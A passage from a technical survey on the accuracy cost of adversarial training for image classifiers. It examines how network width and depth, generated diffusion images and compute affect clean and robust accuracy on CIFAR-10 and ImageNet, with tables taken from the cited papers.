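| TRADES | 1 | 76.26 | 47.81 | 21.52 | 62.7 |
| TRADES | 5 | 84.44 | 54.45 | 13.82 | 64.5 |
| TRADES | 10 | 84.90 | 54.18 | 13.07 | 63.8 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 1 | 77.30 | 47.99 | 18.49 | 62.1 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 5 | 85.82 | 50.87 | 11.36 | 59.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 10 | 85.62 | 50.12 | 11.50 | 58.5 |

With TRADES, the fall in stability between width 1 and width 10 is harmless, because the wide network made fewer mistakes that no attack can alter and its correct answers were, if anything, slightly more stable. With the other method, widening the network reduced the share of correct answers that survived the attack from 62.1% to 58.5%. Robust accuracy still rose, but only because the wide network gave more correct answers before the attack.

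Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability by how steeply the loss can rise around an image. If L is the largest gradient of the loss anywhere within the budget (the local Lipschitz constant), the attacker can raise the loss by at most εL. They prove that for a network of width m and depth H

$$L = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big)$$

so making a network 10 times wider raises this bound about 3.2 times. The proof covers fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values and whose first and last layers never change. It also gives only an upper limit, and a higher limit doesn't imply that wide networks actually reach it. The measurements are more persuasive. Wu and colleagues recorded the largest gradient along each training attack on their WideResNets, and it was generally larger for the wider ones.

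This also explains why wide networks need a larger robustness weight. A wide network easily lowers its loss on clean images, while the penalty for unstable answers stays relatively high, so at a fixed weight the balance shifts toward clean accuracy. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues found the best weight on a very narrow network, noted the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty, and adjusted the weight on wider networks to keep that ratio. This method gave weights of 9.1, 14.4 and 16.4 for widths 1, 5 and 10, close to the 9, 12 and 18 found by a full search. DenseNet, a different design, followed the same pattern, with a best weight of 6 for a narrow version and 12 for a wide one.

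Increasing the weight reduces clean accuracy much less in wide networks than in narrow ones. Wu and colleagues doubled the weight in the method of Mądry and colleagues from 1 to 2. At width 1, clean accuracy fell by 7.6 points, from 77.30% to 69.67%, and robust accuracy fell slightly too. At width 10, clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, and robust accuracy rose by 5.7, from 50.12% to 55.78%. These figures come from a 20-step PGD attack, so they may overstate the gain in robustness.

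Under TRADES, clean accuracy rose 8.6 points from width 1 to width 10. That experiment had no ordinarily trained networks for comparison, but a similar narrow network in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues reached 92.7% with ordinary training. Ordinary training could therefore gain at most 7.3 points from extra width, and in practice gained 2.5, so the cost in points almost certainly shrank. The paper with the TRADES results disputes a different claim, that width reliably improves robustness.

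### Diminishing returns beyond width 10

Most of the benefit seems to come from enlarging very small networks. With the method of Mądry and colleagues at its usual weight, Wu and colleagues gained 8.5 points of clean accuracy between widths 1 and 5 and nothing between widths 5 and 10. Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, started where those experiments stopped. They trained WideResNets at every combination of four depths and three widths on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. For most sizes they trained two networks and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on held-out images. They attacked it with a combination of strong attacks that closely matches AutoAttack. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent:

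| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 86.91 / 51.79 | 86.87 / 51.78 |
| 34 | 86.42 / 51.18 | 86.40 / 51.12 | 87.32 / 52.91 |
| 40 | 86.27 / 51.89 | 86.94 / 52.18 | 86.62 / 53.19 |
| 46 | 85.98 / 52.02 | 86.73 / 52.74 | 87.22 / 53.24 |

Doubling the width from 10 to 20, which roughly quadruples the parameters, raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points on average and robust accuracy by 1.3. Going from depth 28 to depth 46 raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points and clean accuracy by only 0.4. Gowal and colleagues concluded that, for the same number of parameters, adding depth can help more than adding width. For example, a WRN-46-15 takes about as long to train as a WRN-28-20, and its robust accuracy was a point higher.

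The clean-accuracy gains are hard to separate from noise, because retraining the smallest of these networks changed its clean accuracy by about as much as doubling the width did. Ordinary training probably also gains a little accuracy from extra width. The accuracy cost may therefore have fallen by less than a point across this range, or not at all. The robust-accuracy gains are more reliable, because robust accuracy varied by only ±0.23 points between runs.

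The paper's best recipe, which combined TRADES with a smoother activation function and weight averaging over training, shows the same flattening. A WRN-34-20 with 186 million parameters reached 85.64% clean and 56.86% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A WRN-70-16 with 267 million reached 85.29% and 57.20%, trading 0.35 points of clean accuracy for 0.34 points of robust accuracy. Training the WRN-28-10 with 500,000 additional unlabeled photographs raised its clean accuracy by 6.1 points, more than any enlargement in the table.

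### What recent work adds

These experiments are at least six years old, and newer ones rarely set out to test the effect of size. *ExGrad* (2026), which proposes a change to adversarial training, includes ordinary PGD training at two sizes as a baseline. A WRN-28-4 reached 83.00% clean accuracy and 49.12% under AutoAttack, while a WRN-34-10, with roughly eight times the parameters, reached 85.74% and 51.84%. Both accuracies rose by 2.7 points. The accuracy cost probably fell, because standard training would also have had to gain 2.7 points to keep it the same, and Mądry and colleagues gained less than that from a network 100 times larger. This comparison again lacks networks of the same sizes trained without adversarial examples, so the change in cost can't be calculated directly.

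No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train both standard and adversarially trained networks at a range of sizes on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images, although one may exist.

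## How much of the later narrowing on CIFAR-10 came from generated training data?

Most of the narrowing came from generated data. In 2020, the best robust networks trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images had about 85% clean accuracy. By 2024, the best robust networks had passed 93%. Developers had by then moved to larger networks, trained them for longer, and added up to hundreds of millions of extra images, most of them computer-generated. With the network held at one size, the extra images and longer training account for roughly nine-tenths of the gain in clean accuracy. Making the network about seven times larger adds only about one more point of clean accuracy, though it matters more for robust accuracy.

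### Half a million unlabeled photographs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, kept the network at one size and enlarged the training set. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much bigger collection of small photographs, so they looked there for more images of the same kind. Their method, robust self-training, works like this:

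1. Train a WRN-28-10 to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class for everything else. Use its scores to pick 50,000 new photographs for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that are close to a test image.
2. Train another WRN-28-10 in the ordinary way on the labeled CIFAR-10 images, and have it guess a label for each of the 500,000 new photographs. These guesses are known as pseudo-labels.
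3. Train a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES at β = 6 on both sets, filling half of each batch with CIFAR-10 images and half with the new photographs.

Carmon and colleagues also trained the same network on the extra photographs without adversarial inputs. That makes this one of the few experiments with a standard counterpart for both training sets. The accuracies below are theirs, and the last three rows follow from them:

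| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack (%) | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| Accuracy cost (points) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Errors after adversarial training, as a multiple of errors before | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.48 | 1.12 |

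The accuracy lost to robustness shrank on all three measures while robust accuracy rose by 8 points, so the network did not keep its clean accuracy by giving up robustness. A difference in training settings slightly weakens the comparison. Carmon and colleagues' own settings led to overfitting without the extra photographs, so they used the TRADES team's settings for the CIFAR-10-only network and stopped training early.

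The returns diminished quickly. Adding 100,000 photographs gave about half the gain of adding 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems made the trend hard to judge. The choice of photographs also matters, since Gowal and colleagues gained 0.7 points of robust accuracy over Carmon's set by picking their own 500,000 from the same collection. Correct labels matter much less. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a network trained on 531,000 extra images had 86.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels.

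### How the generated images are made, labeled and mixed

Few datasets come with a large pool of similar unlabeled photographs, but a diffusion model can generate a substitute. The model learns to remove noise from images, then produces new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it can produce millions more.

Two papers from 2021 used images from an early diffusion model called DDPM. Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, added 1 million of them, and Gowal's team, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, added 100 million. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, then replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM, and kept almost the same training pipeline as Rebuffi's. They proceeded as follows:

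1. Ask EDM for images of a particular class, so that each image arrives with its label. The 2021 papers used a version of DDPM that could not take such requests, so a classifier had to guess the labels.
2. Generate 5 million images, score each with an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, and keep the top 20% in each class. For training sets larger than 1 million, skip this selection and use every image.
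3. Fill a fixed share of every batch with real images, 30% when using 1 million generated images and 20% when using more.

An epoch still contains 50,000 images (at the 30% setting, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated). The extra images therefore add no training time unless the developer trains for more epochs.

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by their FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The DDPM images had an FID of 3.28, and Wang's EDM images had an FID of 1.82. To test the effect of quality, Wang and colleagues also made EDM images with 5 cleaning steps instead of 20, which raised the FID to 35.54. A WRN-28-10 trained with 1 million of these poor images reached 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy, compared with 91.12% and 63.35% with the 20-step images. Even the poor images gave over 4 points more clean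 accuracy than using no generated images.

Gowal's team trained a WRN-28-10 with 100 million DDPM images to 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. Wang's network of the same size, trained with 1 million EDM images for a fifth as many epochs, had nearly the same robust accuracy (63.35%) and 3.6 points more clean accuracy. Some of that gain may come from settings other than the generated images. In Wang's tests, label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

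### More images for a network of one size

Wang and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack. The right-hand column subtracts each clean accuracy, the best the network reached during training, from the 96.15% that the same architecture reached in their hands after ordinary training:

| Generated images | Clean (%) | Robust, best checkpoint (%) | Robust, end of training (%) | Points below the standard network |
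|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 11.6 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 8.0 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 5.4 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 5.0 |
| 10 million | 91.25 | 64.19 | 64.28 | 4.9 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 4.9 |

The loss of clean accuracy fell by more than half with no change in network size or training time. The standard network was not trained on the generated images, so the true loss is probably a little higher than the column shows. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, extra photographs raised the standard network's accuracy by 0.4 points.

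The generated images also prevented the drop in robust accuracy late in training that Rice and colleagues had found. Without them, the network lost 9 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, but with 500,000 or more it lost almost none.

The gains almost stopped beyond about a million images. Wang and colleagues thought this was because a WRN-28-10 is too small to make use of so much data. Their other results suggest that short training was at least part of the reason. With 20 million images, a larger batch size and 2,400 epochs instead of 400, the same network reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Longer training helped only because of the extra images. Without them, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's clean accuracy from 84.41% to 83.60% and also lowered its robust accuracy.

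### Network size and images side by side

Several teams trained both a WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, and a WRN-70-16, with 267 million. Wang and colleagues list the 2021 results beside their own, and the WRN-70-16 trained without extra images comes from Gowal and colleagues' 2020 paper. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Going down a column shows the effect of the images (and, in places, of longer training) at one network size, and going across a row shows the effect of size:

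| Extra images | WRN-28-10 (%) | WRN-70-16 (%) | Gain from size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 / 54.37 | 85.29 / 57.20 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| 1 million, DDPM | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 1.2 / 3.5 |
| 100 million, DDPM | 87.50 / 63.38 | 88.74 / 66.11 | 1.2 / 2.7 |
| 1 million, EDM | 91.12 / 63.35 | 91.98 / 65.54 | 0.9 / 2.2 |
| 50 million, EDM | 92.27 / 67.17 | 93.25 / 70.69 | 1.0 / 3.5 |

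The row for 1 million EDM images is the best controlled, because one team trained both networks with the same batch size for the same number of epochs. When Wang and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 five times with those settings, its clean accuracy varied by ±0.15 points, so a gain of 0.9 points is unlikely to be noise. In the bottom row, the larger network also trained longer (2,000 epochs instead of 1,600).

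The best WRN-70-16 has 8.7 points more clean accuracy than the WRN-28-10 trained without extra images. Adding 20 million generated images without training any longer accounts for 6.6 of those points, taking the WRN-28-10 from 84.55% to 91.17%. Training it six times longer, with larger batches, adds 1.3 points, and switching to the WRN-70-16 adds the last 0.8. The same steps raise robust accuracy by 9.9, 3.0 and 3.4 points, so the larger network accounts for about a fifth of the gain in robust accuracy but only about a tenth of the gain in clean accuracy.

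The WRN-70-16's 0.9-point lead in clean accuracy probably understates what size could do, since the larger network was also more robust and could have given up some robustness for clean accuracy. In Wang's tests on the WRN-28-10, lowering the TRADES weight from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0. If the WRN-70-16 has a similar trade-off, giving up half of its 2.2-point lead in robust accuracy could widen its lead in clean accuracy to about 2 points. The same adjustment would also increase the measured effect of the generated images on clean accuracy, since they raised robust accuracy by much more than size did.

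Model size seems to matter more on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes. With 1 million EDM images and matched training, the WRN-70-16 had 70.21% clean accuracy and the WRN-28-10 had 68.06%, a gap of 2.2 points. Generated images still made the bigger difference, as the best WRN-70-16 trained without them had 60.86% clean accuracy, compared with 75.22% for the one trained with 50 million.

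### A scaling law for size, images and image quality

These comparisons involve only two network sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues covered a much wider range and fitted a formula to the results, much as AI developers do to predict how a language model's loss will fall with more parameters and text. They worked in these steps:

1. Choose eight WideResNets, from a WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to a WRN-82-16 with 316 million.
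2. Generate images at seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. They got these by using three diffusion-type generators and varying the number of cleaning steps in one of them.
3. Train the networks with TRADES at β = 5 on 5 to 100 million images of a single quality, showing each image essentially once.
4. Attack the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and record each network's loss.
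5. Fit a formula to the losses, first on the best images alone and then on three other quality levels to find the effect of FID.

The formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The exponent β is unrelated to the TRADES weight. The three terms are the loss that a larger network could remove, the loss that more images could remove, and a floor that neither can lower. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and image quality enters through the other two constants:

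$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Lower-quality images raise the minimum loss and reduce how much additional images can lower the loss. The formula accurately predicted the losses at two image-quality levels that Bartoldson and colleagues left out when fitting it.

With their best images (FID 1.65), the terms come out as follows:

| Term | Smallest setting | Largest setting |
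|---|---|---|
| Network size (6 million to 316 million parameters) | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Number of images (5 million to 100 million) | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Floor | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Doubling either the parameters or the images removes about 15% of the corresponding term. Even at the largest settings, the floor accounts for most of the remaining loss. With perfect images (an FID of 0), the floor would fall to 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert that to a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to what the people in their small study achieved on attacked images.

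The formula agrees fairly well with the results from other teams. With Bartoldson's conversion from loss to accuracy, it predicts that going from 36 million to 267 million parameters raises robust accuracy by about 2.9 points. The gains in the table of WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 results range from 2.2 to 3.5 points.

However, the formula describes how well adversarial training works overall as networks and datasets grow, not how much accuracy networks lose to it. The loss in step 4 is the TRADES loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images. It can fall because a network classifies clean images better, because its answers become more stable, or both, and the formula can't separate these. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained no standard counterparts, so the fit doesn't show how much accuracy each network lost to adversarial training.

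The networks saw each image only about once, so training on 20 times as many images also meant training for 20 times as long, and the data term, D, therefore includes the effect of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues also left networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images out of the fit. These networks had higher losses than the formula predicts, apparently because they were too small for so much data. Including them barely changed the fitted constants, but their higher losses suggest that the benefit of more data depends on network size, and that a small network can't fully make up for its size with more images.

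### A smaller network on the same compute

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images, so for a fixed budget a developer has to choose between a larger network and more images. According to the formula, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, but a larger share of the compute should go to the network when they are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that Wang's record-holding WRN-70-16 was too large for its training budget.

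They tested this by training a WRN-82-8 on the same compute as the WRN-70-16. The smaller network has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many, and could train on about 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, beating the WRN-70-16's record of 70.69%, and 93.11% clean accuracy, compared with 93.25%. For clean accuracy, the extra images almost exactly made up for the smaller network across this range.

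Bartoldson and colleagues made further gains by increasing model size and training data together. Their WRN-94-16, with 366 million parameters, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images. Judging by the number of parameters and images, this took about seven times the compute of Wang's record and improved on it by 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 of robust accuracy. Like Wang, they mixed in real CIFAR-10 images, one for every seven generated. A network they trained on generated images alone still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

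### Diminishing returns from compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that extra compute buys little. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size (from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16), the loss, the number of attack steps, the training length and whether the training data included 1 million DDPM images. They divided the runs into 19 bands of training compute, took the most robust network in each band and fitted

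$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times \text{compute}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute raises robust accuracy by about 2.3% of its current value, or 1.4 points for a network at 60%. The fit is fairly loose (R² = 0.76) and covers only robust accuracy, so it doesn't show how compute affects the accuracy cost.

Their runs also suggest that size and data interact. Without generated images, results depended heavily on the choice of loss and on whether training used weight averaging. With generated images, those choices mattered less, network size mattered more, and results improved noticeably faster with compute. This fits Bartoldson's formula, in which a network gains from both size and data, and it may explain why enlarging networks beyond width 10 did so little on the 50,000 real images alone.

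Debenedetti and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with 1 million generated images using the settings from Gowal's team, but got 59.92% robust accuracy instead of the reported 63.58%. They checked the code and settings carefully and could not find the reason. The difference is larger than any gain from size in the table of WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 results, so comparing models trained by a single team, like Wang's matched pair, is a much safer way to measure the effect of size than comparing models from different teams.

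### The points still lost

Bunzel found no published standard counterpart for the two largest networks here, the WRN-70-16 and the WRN-94-16, so the best available reference is the 96.15% of Wang's standard WRN-28-10, which gives these gaps:

| Adversarially trained network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Points below 96.15% | Errors, as a multiple of the standard network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
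| WRN-28-10, real images only | 36 | 84.55 | 54.37 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| WRN-28-10, generated images | 36 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| WRN-82-8, generated images | 79 | 93.11 | 71.59 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| WRN-70-16, generated images | 267 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| WRN-94-16, generated images | 366 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The gap for the WRN-28-10 fell by 7.9 points without any change in the network. Moving to a network ten times larger, with far more images and compute, reduced the gap by only another 1.2 points.

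Even that 1.2 is uncertain, because the reference, at 96.15%, is a 36-million-parameter network trained only on real images. A standard WRN-94-16 trained on the same 500 million samples would probably do better. If it reached 97.5%, the largest network's accuracy gap would be 3.8 points, about the same as the smallest network's in the table, and adversarial training would multiply its errors by 2.5. Settling this would require training that standard network.

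The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, at the usual budget of 8/255, is a 2024 WRN-94-16 modified after training with a method called MeanSparse. It has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than that of Bartoldson's network, which has the same architecture, but its clean accuracy is no higher. The survey stops at 2024, so a newer record may exist.

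*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested another use of diffusion models and found that adversarial training improved consistently when the classifier also learned to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

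## Does the cost shrink on ImageNet and with billion-image training sets?

On ImageNet, robust networks usually lose less clean accuracy as they grow, but how much less depends on the network design and the standard network used for comparison. Among ResNets trained the same way on the full dataset, the loss roughly halves as the network grows 19-fold. Among vision transformers, it falls by a few points or stays flat. Adding a billion captioned web images to the training data raises a robust transformer's clean accuracy about twice as much as a sevenfold increase in parameters does.

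The dataset here is ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training images, about 25 times as many as CIFAR-10.

### ResNets from 12 million to 223 million parameters

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) ran the best-matched experiment while studying a different question, whether robust networks all learn similar internal representations. They used networks of several sizes, each trained normally and at several perturbation budgets. They took some from an earlier project and trained the rest with the same settings (90 passes over the data and a three-step PGD attack).

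Their budgets use the ℓ2 norm, so they can't be compared directly with 4/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 3 spread evenly over a 224×224 color image alters each value by about 2/255. The right-hand columns give the accuracy cost in points, calculated from their clean accuracies. The two Wide ResNets are ResNet-50s with inner layers two and four times as wide:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Cost at ε = 0.25 | Cost at ε = 0.5 | Cost at ε = 1 | Cost at ε = 3 |
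|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.80 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 75.80 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 | 76.98 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 223.4 | 77.91 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

The accuracy cost falls as networks grow at every perturbation budget, except that the two widest networks tie at the smallest budget. The 100% ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain this trend. At ε = 3, adversarial training multiplied errors by 1.55 for ResNet-18 and 1.37 for Wide ResNet-50-4, and lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.71 and 0.43, respectively.

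The main weakness is that nobody can check whether the networks were equally robust, because the attacks behind the paper's robust accuracies seem to differ in strength. ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 drops only from 62.83% to 59.47% under attack, while Wide ResNet-50-4 drops from 69.67% to 45.17%. On CIFAR-10, wider networks trained with this method were about as robust as narrower ones or more so, which makes it less likely that the wide ImageNet networks kept their clean accuracy by being less robust.

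Parameter count predicts the accuracy loss much less well across designs. VGG-16, an older network with 138 million parameters, lost 16.9 points at ε = 3, about as much as ResNet-18, which has a twelfth as many parameters. DenseNet-161 lost 11.3 points, 1.7 fewer than ResNet-50, despite having slightly fewer parameters.

### The same networks on less data

Klabunde and colleagues repeated the training on ImageNet100, a subset with 100 of the classes and about a tenth of the images. Here the wider network had no consistent advantage:

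| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy at ε = 3 (%) | Cost at ε = 0.25 | Cost at ε = 0.5 | Cost at ε = 1 | Cost at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00 | 69.88 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50 | 69.22 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 11.3 |

The wider network lost less accuracy at ε = 0.5 and more at ε = 3, and the two were nearly tied at the other budgets. With only 5,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the differences at ε = 0.25 and ε = 1 are indistinguishable from noise and the 1.3-point difference at ε = 0.5 is weak evidence. The 2.2-point difference at ε = 3 is probably real for these two pairs of networks, though it comes from single training runs. The extra width didn't improve robustness either. The wider network scored 46.56% under attack and the narrower one 47.54%.

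On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, with almost the same settings, the accuracy lost to robust training at ε = 1 rose with network size, from 7.1 points for ResNet-18 to 23.3 for Wide ResNet-50-4. But accuracy after ordinary training also fell with size, from 93.20% for the small network to 82.52% for the large one, so the ImageNet recipe didn't suit large networks on small pictures. Extra width may help only when there are enough training images. These experiments can't settle that, because 90 passes over a smaller dataset also mean fewer training steps.

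### Much deeper networks

Depth seems to help robustness well past the point where it stops helping ordinary accuracy. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual one, but the attacker had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. Robust accuracy rose substantially all the way to 638 layers, whereas adding layers beyond 152 barely improves an ordinary classifier. They concluded that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

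Xie and Yuille's results support the idea that robustness needs more capacity. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy cost, because their study mainly examined robust accuracy, and a deeper network could become more robust without classifying clean images any better.

Another of Xie and Yuille's experiments is relevant to clean accuracy, though only at a fixed model size. A ResNet-152 trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images classified 20.9% of images correctly under a 2,000-step attack, while one trained only on attacked images reached 39.2%. ResNets contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using averages taken over many training images. Xie and Yuille suspected that clean and attacked images need different averages, so they gave the network two sets of these layers, one for each kind of image, and shared all the other weights.

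With the clean set switched on, the network had 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 78.9% of an ordinary ResNet-152. With the adversarial set switched on, it had 38.3% robust accuracy. A ResNet-152 is therefore large enough to do both jobs with almost all of its weights shared, which suggests that limited capacity isn't the whole cause of the accuracy loss. But someone has to choose the set before the network classifies an image, and at test time nobody knows whether an attacker has altered that image.

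### One transformer design at three sizes

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained three sizes of a design called XCiT at a budget of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and also trained each one normally. The accuracies are theirs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

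| | XCiT-S12 | XCiT-M12 | XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 26 | 46 | 104 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | 80.36 | 81.71 | 82.65 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | 72.34 | 74.04 | 73.76 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 41.78 | 45.24 | 47.60 |
| Accuracy cost (points) | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Errors after adversarial training, as a multiple of errors before | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.51 |

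In these results, the cost stayed flat and then rose as the networks grew. But the largest network had 5.8 points more robust accuracy than the smallest, so the cost might well fall in a comparison at equal robustness. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal also retrained the largest network against a stronger, two-step attack, because it had only 43.78% robust accuracy with the one-step attack used for the others.

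Their paper also shows how much the recipe matters. Ordinary training of transformers works best with heavy augmentation (strong random changes to the training images, such as blending two pictures together) and small weight decay. Adversarial training worked much better with light augmentation and large weight decay. For XCiT-S12, the cost depends on which recipe each network gets:

| Recipe for the standard network | Recipe for the robust network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Cost (points) |
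|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy augmentation | Heavy augmentation | 80.53 → 71.68 | 28.70 | 8.9 |
| Light augmentation | Light augmentation | 78.96 → 72.34 | 41.78 | 6.6 |
| Heavy augmentation | Light augmentation | 80.53 → 72.34 | 41.78 | 8.2 |

When both versions of a network are trained with the same recipe, the robust one is 6.6 points less accurate than the standard one with the light recipe and 8.9 points less accurate with the other. That difference is larger than the differences between the three sizes. The light recipe gives the smaller loss partly because it makes the standard network less accurate. The last row is probably the most useful for choosing between a robust model and an ordinary one, because each network there is trained with the recipe that suits it.

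### Newer designs at two sizes

The most robust ImageNet networks of 2023 used two newer designs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, and Swin is a transformer that processes the image in small windows. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, benchmarked 55 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained versions of both designs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ConvNeXts whose first layer they had replaced with a short stack of convolutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, put the two teams' results side by side. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, in percent:

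| Design and team | Base size (about 89 million parameters) | Large size (about 198 million) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues | 76.0 / 55.8 | 78.0 / 58.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| Swin, Liu and colleagues | 76.2 / 56.2 | 78.9 / 59.6 | 2.7 / 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt with new first layers, Singh and colleagues | 75.2 / 56.3 | 77.0 / 57.7 | 1.8 / 1.4 |

The Singh team's Large network processed only 128 million training samples, compared with 320 million for the Base network, so the team probably underestimated the gain from size.

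The Base networks have good standard counterparts. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, reports 83.8% clean accuracy for ConvNeXt-B and 83.4% for Swin-B after ordinary training on ImageNet-1K. The robust versions therefore lose 7.8 and 7.2 points of clean accuracy, a little less than the 8.5-point average that Bunzel found for robust ImageNet models.

The trend for the Large networks has to be estimated. ConvNeXt's accuracy cost would stay at 7.8 points only if the Large version reached 85.8% after ordinary training, 2 points more than the Base version. That seems unlikely, because ordinary accuracy rose by only 1.7 points from ConvNeXt-T (29 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million), and the increase in size from Base to Large is proportionally smaller. If ordinary accuracy kept growing at the same rate per doubling of parameters, the cost would fall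 by about a point for each of the two designs.

A one-point difference in accuracy is hard to measure here. Wang, Li and colleagues report clean accuracies on 5,000 test images, following the RobustBench leaderboard. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report accuracies for the same ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L on a different sample of 1,000 images, and both networks score 0.8 points higher, at 78.8% and 79.7%. The choice of test images alone shifts accuracy by almost as much as the estimated effect of model size. Two networks tested on the same images are easier to compare, but the standard accuracies come from the full set of 50,000.

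### How AdvXL trains on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues then trained much larger networks on much more data. Their method, AdvXL, makes this affordable by doing most of the training cheaply:

1. Pretrain on images shrunk to 112×112 pixels or less, with an attack of only one or two steps. A transformer does less work when there are fewer patches, so pretraining at 112×112 takes about a quarter of the compute needed at full size.
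2. If the images come from the web with captions instead of class labels, turn each caption into a vector with the text half of a CLIP-style model (CLIP models learn to match images with captions). Keep the text half frozen, and train the image network to place each attacked image near its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch.
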